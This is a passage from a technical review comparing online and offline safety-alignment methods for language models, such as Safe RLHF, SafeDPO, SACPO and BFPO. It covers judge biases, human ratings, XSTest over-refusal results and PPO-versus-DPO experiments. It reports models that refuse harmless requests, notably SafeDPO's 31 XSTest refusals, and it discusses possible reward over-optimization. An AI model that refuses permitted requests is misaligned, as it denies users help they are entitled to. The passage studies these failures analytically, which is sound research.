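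The estimate assumes that one number per model can predict the result of every comparison, which need not be true. A judge might prefer A to B for its tone and B to C for its detail, but C to A for its caution. Kim and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because they compared SafeDPO and Safe RLHF both with SFT and with each other. Applied to the comparisons with SFT under the explain-first template, the formula predicts that SafeDPO will win 64% of the helpfulness comparisons with Safe RLHF and 79% of the harmlessness comparisons. The measured figures, again excluding ties, were 66% and 61%. The prediction is close for helpfulness but 18 points too high for harmlessness, although the change of judge from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 may account for some of the error. The estimate that Safe RLHF would win 71% of harmlessness comparisons with SACPO could therefore be far off, and GPT-4's average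 scores for the two are nearly equal.

Wachi and colleagues compared SACPO with Beaver-v1, while Kim and colleagues compared it with their own Safe RLHF model, which did not share SACPO's starting point. Wachi and colleagues' result can therefore still be right even if Kim and colleagues' model is better than SACPO. The prompts, judges and templates also differed. The two studies most naturally suggest that SACPO beats Beaver-v1 but not necessarily a Safe RLHF model trained differently. Testing all three models on both sets of prompts with one template would resolve most of the uncertainty without any new training.

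### Position, length and the style of refusals

A judge that sees two answers may favour one because of where it appears. The paired templates tell the judge to ignore the order, but it may not do so. The usual safeguard is to grade each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, but none of the three offline studies describes doing this. The bias partly cancels when every method faces the same opponent in the same position, because it affects them all similarly, but it does not cancel in GPT-5.1's direct comparisons. In the one full judgment that Kim and colleagues print, SafeDPO's answer comes first.

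If SafeDPO's answers were always shown first, a bias toward the first answer would have to change the winner in about 11% of comparisons on harmlessness and about 16% on helpfulness to account for its whole lead over Safe RLHF. Biases of that size are possible, but SafeDPO also came out ahead with the single-answer template, which has no first or second position, so position is unlikely to explain its entire advantage.

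The effect of answer length is harder to assess, because Kim and colleagues do not report the average length of each model's answers or adjust the win rates for it. All three templates include a warning against favouring longer answers. The published samples do not show which method a preference for length would help. Beaver-v1's refusal to write a phishing email, printed by Huang and colleagues, is about 240 words long, repeats its advice and ends by thanking the user, while PeCAN's answer is less than half as long. But for the prompt about a colleague who deserves a punch, Beaver-v1 gives one of the shortest answers.

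Judges and their instructions also differ in how they treat refusals. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that accept images, includes scoring rules under which a refusal gets 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a next step or tries to reduce the harm. The high scores, 2 and 3, require detailed, well-reasoned explanations. A one-line refusal to explain how to build a bomb causes no harm but would get 0, so these scores measure the quality of the refusal more than the danger of the answer. Dai and colleagues' harmlessness template has a weaker version of this rule, under which an answer that avoids every listed harm should still try to add helpful information.

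Such rules probably determine most of the harmlessness verdicts between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged Safe RLHF's answers unsafe on only 27 of 798 prompts, and SafeDPO's on none. Yet GPT-5.1 rated one answer more harmless than the other in 94% of their direct comparisons. Unless GPT-5.1 is much stricter than GPT-4, nearly all of those verdicts are choices between two safe answers. If so, SafeDPO's 22-point lead mostly reflects how it phrases a refusal and what it offers instead, and the two models differ by only about 3 points in how often they say something dangerous. The same habit of redirecting the user can lower SafeDPO's scores elsewhere, since GPT-5.1 found that it turns away harmless requests more often than Safe RLHF does.

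## Ratings by people

People who rated answers from SafeDPO and Safe RLHF found almost no difference between them, although GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 both preferred SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues collected these human ratings in the only human evaluation covered here that includes an offline constrained method. Dai and colleagues had earlier used human evaluators to compare the Beaver models with Alpaca-7B.

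### Safe RLHF against its starting model

Dai and colleagues recruited annotators through a data-labelling firm. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answer key. These annotators labelled the training data and marked the finished models' answers as safe or unsafe. The evaluation prompts included questions written for the 14 harm categories, questions from public datasets that were not in the training data, and a tenth of the attacks that researchers had devised against earlier Beaver models.

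Evaluators also compared two models' answers to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They rated Beaver-v3, the model from the third round, 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points above on harmlessness. Those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings gave Beaver-v3 a similar lead on harmlessness, but its lead on helpfulness was 119 points smaller.

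Human ratings improved on both measures over the three rounds. The model was fairly safe by the third round, and Dai and colleagues write that training in that round mostly maintained its harmlessness. They give exact human scores only for Beaver-v3. They show the scores for Beaver-v1, the usual baseline in offline studies, only in a plot.

The annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues compared versions from different points in training, using the unified scorers and human ratings on a small test set, and ran the full evaluation only on those that did well. This selection could have made Beaver-v3's figure slightly too low, but it can't account for a drop of 50 percentage points.

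The evaluation is good evidence that Safe RLHF gave these annotators what they wanted. It does not show whether an offline method would have done as well, because every alternative Dai and colleagues trained also used PPO.

### Safe RLHF against SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues had Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and their shared starting model, SFT, each answer the last 100 questions in the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set twice. Five people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, labelled the answers after passing a screening test.

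| Model | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

Both methods improved safety by about 50 points over SFT, a gain far too large to be due to chance. They differ by only 1.1 points on safety and 0.2 points on helpfulness.

With 200 independent responses per method, the standard error of the difference in safety would be

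√(0.932 × 0.068 / 200 + 0.943 × 0.057 / 200) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 3.6 points in Safe RLHF's favour to 5.8 in SafeDPO's. For helpfulness, the standard error is 5 points, so either method could be almost 10 points better.

A model's two answers to the same question are often alike, so the responses are not fully independent. If both answers always received the same label, the standard error for safety would rise to 3.4 points. But two features of the test reduce the error. Both methods answered the same questions, and the published rates seem to average the five raters' labels, since 93.2% of 200 is not a whole number. The true standard error is therefore probably close to 2.4 points, excluding any variation between training runs.

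Kim and colleagues fairly describe the two methods as comparable, but the test is too small to show that they are equally safe. The raters judged 6.8% of Safe RLHF's answers unsafe. If that figure is exact, the interval is consistent with a true rate for SafeDPO of about 1% to 10%. Reliably detecting a real difference of 1.1 points would take roughly 7,600 independent responses per method.

The human result is compatible with GPT-4's 3.4-point gap in the share of safe answers, but harder to reconcile with the unified cost model's 7.9-point gap. Both gaps come from the full set of test prompts, and the last 100 questions may not be typical of it. Those questions do seem about as risky as the full set, since the raters judged 43% of SFT's answers to them safe, and the cost model classified 45% of SFT's answers to the full set as safe.

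Rater error could also hide a difference in safety. The raters labelled 5.7% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe, whereas GPT-4 labelled none unsafe on the full set. GPT-4 may have missed some harmful answers, but people may also have marked some harmless ones as unsafe. If careless or unusually strict labelling lowers every model's score by a few points, two very safe models will both score around 95%, even if one is safer.

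The description of the procedure leaves some doubt about how carefully the raters read the answers. If all five raters labelled every answer, each judged 600. The estimated time on the consent form is 30 minutes, or three seconds per answer, so the raters presumably worked for longer or over several sessions. The instructions on the form are to choose the more helpful of two answers, but the published results are shares of answers labelled helpful. These shares are probably not win rates among the three models, because they average 62%, and win rates would average 50% if there were no ties.

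### Why people rated SFT the most helpful

SFT had the lowest helpfulness score of the eight models under both the unified reward model and GPT-4, yet people rated it far more helpful than Safe RLHF or SafeDPO. This is mainly because Kim and colleagues told the raters to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness. The raters therefore counted an answer as helpful if it explained how to do something harmful, but not if it declined and suggested something better.

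In one example from Kim and colleagues, a frustrated pet owner wants to mistreat the animal without anyone noticing. One answer suggests ways to avoid detection, and the other suggests ways to calm down and people to talk to. Kim and colleagues instructed the raters to label the first answer helpful but harmful, and the second unhelpful but harmless. In the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, the first answer is labelled both less helpful and more harmful than the second. The unified reward model learned from similar labels, so it can give a safe redirection a high helpfulness score. GPT-4 also tends to score harmful answers as unhelpful.

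The difference in labelling probably only partly explains the reward model's scores. DPO-helpful, which was trained on the dataset's helpfulness labels, was less safe than SFT, yet it still received the highest helpfulness score from the unified reward model. If those labels usually favoured the safer answer, training on them should have made the model safer.

Another likely reason is that people gave a yes-or-no label, while a reward model scores degrees of quality. A rater can label both a brief, clumsy answer and a thorough one as helpful, but the reward model may score them far apart. SFT could therefore earn a "helpful" label on most questions by answering them directly, while still writing worse answers than the other models.

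Helpfulness fell from 87% to about 50% mostly because Safe RLHF and SafeDPO gave fewer direct answers that the raters considered unsafe. The safety and helpfulness rates limit how many answers could have been both safe and helpful. For SFT, the share must be at least 43.0 + 86.8 − 100 = 29.8%, and it can't exceed the 43.0% that were safe. The same calculation gives 42.9% to 49.7% for Safe RLHF and 44.2% to 49.9% for SafeDPO. Apart from sampling error, both methods therefore produced at least about as many safe and helpful answers as SFT, and possibly many more.

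### What "helpful" means for a harmful request

Under the raters' instructions, an answer is helpful if it does what the user asked. Kim and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they chose this literal definition for the pet question because it made the raters more consistent. It also keeps helpfulness separate from harm, as the constrained objective does.

The disadvantage is that a bare refusal and a thoughtful alternative get the same label. The pet owner may want help with their frustration as well as an answer, and only the safe answer addresses the frustration. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that helpfulness is ambiguous when a request combines a harmful aim with an emotional need.

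Kim and colleagues use the broader meaning of "helpful" in their own conference slide on SafeDPO. Their example is a user who is upset and might do something bad. They label a plain refusal "Safe & Unhelpful" and an offer to help the user cope "Safe & Helpful", and they rank the offer highest. Under the instructions for the pet question, the raters would have labelled both responses unhelpful, so the human test could not measure whether SafeDPO produces the kind of response that Kim and colleagues rank highest.

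Dai and colleagues intended their annotators to use something close to the literal definition of helpfulness. Their guidelines base helpfulness on clarity, relevance and quality, and treat it as distinct from harmlessness. But the researchers found that annotators could have trouble separating the two, so they wrote guides with examples.

Their results suggest that evaluators often gave credit for safe alternatives anyway. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers about 53% of the time and Beaver-v3 about 2%. With one answer per prompt, Alpaca-7B's answer must have been harmful and Beaver-v3's harmless on at least half of the prompts. If evaluators had always rated the harmful answer more helpful on those prompts, Beaver-v3 could have won at most about half of the helpfulness comparisons. Its Elo lead implies that it won 89%, which would require winning at least three-quarters of the comparisons in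 which only Alpaca-7B's answer was harmful.

This estimate is rough, because the Elo scores summarize comparisons among four models, and some of Alpaca-7B's harmful answers may have been poorly written. Evaluators may also have rewarded detail. In the samples that Dai and colleagues print, Beaver-v3 usually explains its refusal at length, and when asked about murder weapons it suggests a crisis centre. A preference for detail would fit the results for DPO-helpful, which was trained on the same kind of labels and gives detailed answers to harmful requests.

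The two human evaluations mostly measured different things and tested different Safe RLHF models, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether Safe RLHF makes a model more helpful.

The choice of definition also affects what the tie between Safe RLHF and SafeDPO means. Raters judged 57% of SFT's answers unsafe, so many of the 100 questions probably had no answer that was both literal and safe. A very safe model could then score only slightly above 50% for helpfulness, however well it handled those questions. Both methods scored about 50%, and the test would have given the same result even if one wrote much better refusals.

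GPT-5.1 may have rated SafeDPO as more helpful largely because of the quality of SafeDPO's refusals, so the tie in the human ratings does not contradict that result. People might also favor SafeDPO if they could credit a refusal for offering a good alternative. Asking raters separately whether each answer did what the user asked and whether it offered anything else of value would be more informative.

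### Other human comparisons

The SafeDPO study appears to be the only published human comparison of an offline constrained method with PPO-Lagrangian training, so there is no human evidence comparing C-DPO, SACPO, MoCAN, PeCAN or PD-DPO with Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues also left their ordinary DPO models out of the human test, so it is unknown whether people would see any advantage in SafeDPO over a model trained only on the harmlessness labels.

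The closest comparison is between ordinary PPO and DPO, neither with a limit on harm. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), people compared models trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO won 45% of the comparisons with DPO, lost 29% and tied the rest. It won 38% and lost 33% against an iterative version of DPO.

These results favour online training, but the sample may be small. If each comparison used 100 pairs of answers, PPO's lead over DPO would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its lead over iterative DPO could easily be due to chance. The results also concern general preference, so they do not show which approach better balances helpfulness against a limit on harm.

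In the same experiment, GPT-4 also judged the answers and agreed with the human verdict in 60% of the comparisons between PPO and DPO and 61% of those between PPO and iterative DPO. Both rates are well above chance, given three possible verdicts. Disagreements on individual answers can cancel out when a judge ranks whole models, but they won't if the judge consistently prefers one method's style.

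## Over-refusal and prompts outside the training data

Many of the questions in the human evaluation, which came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, were harmful, so a model that refuses too readily would have lost little in that test. Over-refusal means refusing, wholly or partly, to answer a harmless request. Kim and colleagues measured it with XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

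### XSTest results

GPT-5.1 judged the answers. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-helpful | 0 | 171 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 1 | 147 |
| DPO-harmless | 10 | 37 |
| Safe RLHF | 8 | 31 |
| P-SACPO | 3 | 31 |
| SACPO | 6 | 28 |
| SafeDPO | 31 | 0 |

SafeDPO refused 23 more harmless prompts than Safe RLHF and gave 31 fewer unsafe answers. These gaps are about four and six standard errors, too large to come from chance in the choice of prompts. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the 200 prompts, but its true rate may not be zero, since a model that answers unsafely 1.5% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of answering all 200 safely.

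Safe RLHF, SACPO and P-SACPO perform too similarly to rank, and DPO-harmless is only slightly worse. SafeDPO is the only safety-trained model that differs clearly from the others, so the results do not show a consistent difference between online and offline training.

SafeDPO's safety also held up better on these new prompts. Safe RLHF's share of safe answers fell from about 97% on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, as judged by GPT-4, to 84.5% here. Part of that drop must come from the change of judge and from the prompts, all 200 of which are harmful. But SafeDPO scored 100% on both sets, so its lead grew from about 3 points to 15.5.

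Kim and colleagues counted partial and full refusals together, so it is unclear how many of SafeDPO's 31 refusals gave the user nothing useful. Some may have redirected the user, as SafeDPO's answers to harmful requests often do.

The better model depends on the requests it will receive. If a service gets ten borderline harmless prompts for every harmful one, switching from Safe RLHF to SafeDPO would add about six refusals for each unsafe answer it prevents. With equal numbers of each, the switch would add about 0.6 refusals per unsafe answer prevented.

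### Does a ban on unsafe responses cause over-refusal?

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to SafeDPO's ban on every unsafe response, which they suggest makes the model cautious when a harmless prompt shares words with a harmful one. Methods that limit only the average cost can leave some probability on risky responses, which may reduce over-refusal.

Under the formula for the optimal model, the ban should not cause over-refusal, because it removes only unsafe responses and a direct answer to a harmless prompt is safe. If that answer is also more helpful than a refusal, training should raise its probability relative to the refusal. A limit on average cost could encourage more caution than the ban, because it subtracts λ times the cost from every response's reward, and a refusal may have a slightly lower cost than a direct answer. If the ban does cause over-refusal, the trained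 model must fall short of the optimum and carry over a habit of refusing that it learned on harmful prompts.

Plain DPO can also over-refuse, even without a ban. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, DPO models refused every harmful prompt and 11% of harmless ones, close to SafeDPO's 100% and 12.4% on XSTest. The DPO models' refusals were mostly in poor Hausa, with 94–95% rated low quality. Cherednichenko and Klypa also found elevated over-refusal in both plain DPO and SafeDPO.

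DPO-harmless refused only 4% in Kim and colleagues' test, with neither a ban nor an average limit. Over-refusal can therefore occur without a ban and be avoided without an average limit. DPO's different results across these studies also suggest that the base model and training settings matter, as well as the type of constraint.

### The margin and the choice of pairs

SafeDPO's margin, Δ, is a plausible alternative cause. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the strength of each update is proportional to

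σ(Δ − βg),

where g is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities in favour of the safe response. At β = 0.1 and Δ = 0, the strength starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.01 by g = 50. At Δ = 10, the setting in the XSTest comparison, it starts above 0.9999 and is still 0.5 at g = 100. SafeDPO therefore keeps pushing safe and unsafe responses apart long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped.

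Kim and colleagues warn that a very large margin can damage the model in this way, and they saw helpfulness fall at Δ = 50. Nguyen and colleagues found that a BSO penalty of 40 or more also lowered helpfulness without making the model safer, and they describe the model as over-avoiding risky answers. Both groups tested on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, so neither result shows how the margin or penalty affects refusals of harmless requests.

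The DPO control DPO-SafeBetter trains on the pairs that SafeDPO leaves in their original order. Like SafeDPO, it discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. It refused only one harmless prompt, so discarding those pairs does not by itself cause over-refusal. SafeDPO adds the margin and the swapped pairs, in which a safe but less helpful response is preferred to an unsafe one. These swapped pairs could teach a model to withhold information.

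DPO-harmless also trains on most of those pairs in the swapped order, because its labels prefer the safer response. It has no margin and refused 10 harmless prompts, compared with SafeDPO's 31. The margin therefore seems the most likely cause of the extra refusals, but the two methods differ in other ways. DPO-harmless also trains on pairs of two unsafe responses, which may teach the model less strongly that refusing is best, and it ranks pairs of two safe responses by harmlessness instead of helpfulness.

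Kim and colleagues had already trained SafeDPO with no margin and DPO-harmless with a margin of 10. Running XSTest on those two models would help considerably in separating the causes.

### Refusals copied from the data

The refusals in a fixed dataset may be unlike anything the model would write. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), using refusals written by people as the preferred responses in DPO made the model refuse more often and lose other abilities, but these side effects did not appear when the model was prompted to write the refusals itself. *PolicyAlign* (2026) also has the model learn from its own responses, written with a safety policy in view. It reduced successful attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, to zero for three base models, while existing training-based methods made models much less willing to answer harmless XSTest prompts.

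The choice of preference pairs also affects over-refusal. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on carefully selected pairs raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from about 8% to 19%. With standard sampling-based selection, safety reached 100%, but these refusals rose as high as 48%.

Refusals copied from the training data cannot by themselves explain SafeDPO's result, because SACPO and DPO-harmless learned from the same dataset and refused far less. They may help explain why plain DPO over-refused in Cherednichenko and Klypa's study but rarely did so in Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues' starting model had already been fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, including its refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned newer base models on general instructions, and these models were probably less likely to produce the same refusals before preference training.

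### The missing frontier

No published study appears to plot refusals of harmless prompts against unsafe answers across a range of settings for both Safe RLHF and an offline constrained method. Kim and colleagues give only one point for each model. SafeDPO is safer but Safe RLHF refuses less, so both could lie on the same Pareto frontier, with SafeDPO at the more cautious end. Training Safe RLHF with stricter cost limits would test this. If it reached zero unsafe answers with fewer refusals than SafeDPO's 31, it would beat SafeDPO. If it needed more, SafeDPO would have the better trade-off at that level of safety.

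Among offline studies, Cherednichenko and Klypa's comes closest to measuring a frontier between safety, refusals and helpfulness. They trained Llama-3.1 with DPO, SafeDPO and Suan at several values of β and measured all three outcomes at each value. Changing β did not predictably control how far the DPO and SafeDPO models moved from the reference model. At β = 0.01, the DPO model's writing became so poor that its safety score meant little. A frontier for these methods therefore also needs a check on the quality of the answers.

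Other trade-off plots use win rates instead. Wachi and colleagues use GPT-4 win rates for both axes, and *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) plots average safety against helpfulness win rate. A low win rate can result from refusals, but also from errors or dull writing.

### Does Safe RLHF exaggerate safety?

Wachi and colleagues write that Safe RLHF "often suffers from an issue called exaggerated safety behaviors", meaning that it produces harmless but unhelpful answers. They cite Bianchi and colleagues for this claim, but that study examined supervised fine-tuning on safety examples, not Safe RLHF. Wachi and colleagues report no refusal rate from their own experiments.

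The win rates provide little evidence that Beaver-v1 refuses too often. It beat its starting model on about 60% of ordinary requests, which would be unlikely if it often refused them. SACPO did better, but that is not evidence of over-refusal by Beaver-v1.

Wachi and colleagues' sample answers show clumsy refusals more than excessive ones. When asked how to expose someone's private information online, Beaver-v3 repeats the same warnings until the answer breaks off mid-sentence. The answer is poorly written, but refusing was reasonable because the request was harmful. Beaver-v1 is too permissive when asked about cheating in an exam, and suggests a method.

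The best available measurement of over-refusal comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested the methods on XSTest. Safe RLHF refused 8 harmless prompts and SACPO refused 6, a negligible difference, while SafeDPO, another offline method, refused far more. Kim and colleagues tested their own Safe RLHF model, so the Beaver models could behave differently.

### BFPO on wider benchmarks

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, tested an offline method, BFPO, on both safety benchmarks and ordinary requests. BFPO combines helpfulness and safety in one supervised loss, but it has no explicit limit on harm. For each pair, it sets a target for how far the model should shift towards the more helpful response:

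- 1 if the more helpful response is safe and the other is unsafe
- 0.5 if both are safe
- −0.5 if both are unsafe
- −1 if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe

BFPO's loss is the squared difference between the model's shift in log-odds from the reference model and the target divided by a coefficient τ. A negative target favours the less helpful response, so BFPO learns from pairs of unsafe responses that SafeDPO would discard. Its targets are also finite, whereas SafeDPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the responses widens.

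Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 examples from a general helpfulness dataset and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a strong reference model. For safety, a classifier judged the model's answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful text, and other tests measured whether the model recognizes bias, toxicity and ethical problems. The last column averages the results of these two kinds of safety test.

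| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmless answers | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% | 76.66 |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.71 | 39.71% | 49.03 |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.15 | 89.76% | 74.09 |
| PPO with a public reward model | 10.83 | 64.88% | 61.71 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24% | 77.16 |

BFPO is nearly as safe as DPO trained only on safety data and much better at ordinary requests. Its advantage over IPO is smaller. It scores about 5 points higher on harmless answers and almost the same on helpfulness. Part of BFPO's result comes from drawing equal numbers of safety and general examples for each batch. Removing both this balancing and a constant that shifts the targets lowered the share of harmless answers to 88.76% and raised the AlpacaEval score to 15.59.

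Zhang and colleagues did not train a PPO-Lagrangian baseline. Their PPO baseline takes its scores for both goals from one public reward model, with no cost model or adjustable multiplier. They suspect that this reward model did not separate good and bad responses clearly enough, so the baseline's weak result is little evidence for or against Safe RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues include a published Beaver model in a separate comparison, which is mainly about the claim that BFPO needs less data and labour. Beaver scored 1.00 on AlpacaEval and 71.80 on average safety, below BFPO on both. But Beaver has an older base model and different training data, so the gap may not come from the choice between online and offline training. They did not measure refusals of harmless prompts either.

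### Adversarial prompts, general capability and later fine-tuning

DPO's safety scores on public sets of harmful requests can vary widely between studies. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), Mistral-7B trained with DPO on the safer responses in PKU-SafeRLHF safely answered 45.2% of AdvBench prompts, and Llama-3-8B 78.3%. A variant of DPO that concentrates training on the start of each response raised these figures to 82.1% and 87.3%. Zhang and colleagues' safety-only DPO model, also based on Mistral-7B, scored 97% on a group of tests that includes AdvBench. The two studies used different fine-tuning, classifiers and prompt sets, and a gap this large makes it risky to compare a Safe RLHF score from one study with a DPO score from another.

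These prompts mostly ask for harmful content directly. Jailbreaks, which disguise or reword a request to get past a model's safety training, are a harder test. Cherednichenko and Klypa leave jailbreaks, and comparisons with reinforcement learning, to future work. No published test appears to apply the same jailbreaks to a Safe RLHF model and an offline constrained model trained from the same starting point.

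Cherednichenko and Klypa found large losses of general capability in some SafeDPO models, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes severe damage to instruction following in a baseline called Safe-DPO, probably the same method. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's limited safety gains to overfitting and propose adjusting how strongly it trains on each response in a pair. None of these tests included a matched Safe RLHF model, so it is unknown whether online training would have preserved more of the original model's abilities.

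Later fine-tuning could also erase some of the safety gains. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that existing DPO methods often reinforce refusals that the model would be unlikely to write in its natural style, and that safe, helpful responses closer to that style would make the gains more durable. If this is right, Safe RLHF may have an advantage, because PPO reinforces responses that the model already writes. To test this, researchers would need to fine-tune matched Safe RLHF and offline models on the same new data, then measure their safety again.

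## Experiments that isolate the effect of online sampling

Online sampling is only one of the differences between Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Even when Kim and colleagues trained both from the same model, the two methods differed in at least four ways.

| | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | Written by the current model | Fixed dataset |
| Loss | PPO | DPO with a margin |
| Limit on harm | Average cost | Every response |
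| Source of feedback | Learned reward and cost models | Human labels, used directly |

A gap between offline constrained preference training and online Safe RLHF could come from differences in the starting model, prompts, loss, constraint limit, source or amount of feedback, strength of the KL penalty, or tuning effort. To isolate online sampling, an experiment would have to hold all of these constant and change only whether the model writes its training responses before or during training.

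No published experiment appears to do all of this with a limit on harm. A partial substitute is to change one component at a time, starting with DPO on a fixed dataset, then using responses generated by the starting model, then regenerating them as the model changes, and finally replacing DPO with PPO. A group at Tsinghua University ran nearly this sequence on the PKU safety data in 2024.

### PPO and DPO on the same safety labels

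*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues, was the main contrary evidence when the first offline constrained methods appeared. Xu and colleagues merged the helpfulness and safety labels into one preference. If both responses were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. They ran DPO on these preferences and PPO with a reward model fitted to them. They describe no cost model, cost limit or Lagrange multiplier, so their PPO is probably not PPO-Lagrangian, and the experiment tests online training on safety data rather than Safe RLHF itself.

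Another experiment tested iterated DPO. In each round, the latest model generates new responses, a learned reward model picks the better ones, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The new model then becomes the reference model for the next round.

All the models in the table start from Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the Alpaca data and then on safe responses from the safety dataset. The scores come from PKU-Alignment's published reward and cost models, which were not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to the released Beaver model.

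| Training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed dataset | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Training on the starting model's own responses raised the share of safe responses by 15 points, and refreshing them once added another 13. Iterated DPO thus matched PPO on safety, but the helpfulness gap did not narrow and was still about 7 points after four rounds.

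Besides using newer responses, the later rounds added training and weakened the KL penalty, because each round penalized only departure from the previous round's model. If every round reached its optimum with the same reward, each would multiply a response's probability by exp(r/β). Four rounds at β = 0.1 would then have the same target as a single run at β = 0.025. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from the weaker penalty rather than from newer responses.

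### Which pairs the models learn from

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues used a DPO model trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. A model learns little about being helpful from such pairs, so this model's low helpfulness is not a fair measure of what DPO can do. Their appendix has a fairer comparison, in which they removed the same pairs for both methods.

| Pairs used | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe |
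|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| All except pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

Unlike the DPO models, the PPO model trained on all pairs did not have the extra fine-tuning on safe responses, which would have improved its helpfulness.

The middle row is the most relevant to SafeDPO, because discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe makes the labels match SafeDPO's rule exactly. The DPO model in that row is in effect SafeDPO without its margin. PPO beat it by 12 points on safety and 3.4 on helpfulness. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, SafeDPO without a margin roughly matched Safe RLHF.

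In the last row, DPO is slightly safer and much more helpful than PPO. PPO's reward model was trained only on safety, so it could always favour a refusal, and the PPO model often declined to answer. Online training helps only to the extent that the scorer gives useful feedback on the new responses.

PPO's large leads in the other rows may be partly due to over-optimization. PPO's reward model was separate from the models used to score its outputs, but it learned from the same dataset and could share their errors. PPO's average cost of about −12 is also close to what Kim and colleagues' Safe RLHF model scored under the v1.0 cost model, and most of that model's advantage disappeared under the unified cost model. Xu and colleagues report no human or GPT-4 judgments on the safety data that could settle this. On HH-RLHF, which they scored with OpenAssistant's reward model instead of PKU-Alignment's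 models, DPO scored 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterated DPO thus closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

### A better-tuned PPO baseline

Xu and colleagues also trained models from the original LLaMA-7B, Beaver's base model. Their DPO model gave safe responses 93.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for Beaver, but scored 2.70 points lower on helpfulness. Their PPO model gave safe responses 98.6% of the time and scored 0.66 points higher than Beaver on helpfulness. An offline method can therefore be safer than the released Beaver but still less safe and less helpful than a better-trained online model.

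They credit three changes to PPO: normalizing the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model. The changes made a large difference in programming. On introductory problems, PPO with a batch of 64 cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, all three together raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO without them still scored well above DPO. The small batch in Kim and colleagues' Safe RLHF run may therefore have hurt its results less than the programming experiments suggest. Nobody has tested this on the safety data, or with a batch as small as 8.

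### Probability that moves outside the data

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness by what its loss leaves out. Suppose there are three possible responses and the dataset says only that A is better than B. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (π(B) / π(A))^β).

Suppose a preference dataset compares responses A and B but does not include response C. A model that produces A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 0.9% and 9.1% has the same DPO loss as one with 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%, because A is 100 times as likely as B in both. The losses are equal even if C is dangerous or meaningless. PPO favors the first model if the reference model would rarely write C, because PPO samples C during training and applies a KL penalty to it.

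*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that every solution PPO can reach with a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO has other minima too. The proof uses a reference model that never writes one of the responses, whereas a real language model gives every text some probability. It shows that DPO can fail this way, but not how often it does. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave such responses too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error.

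This fits Cherednichenko and Klypa's finding that DPO and SafeDPO lowered the probability of even the preferred responses, since that probability must shift to other responses. It also fits a theoretical result that Du and colleagues prove for a version of PD-DPO that explores online. That result does not depend on how well the original preference data cover the possible responses.

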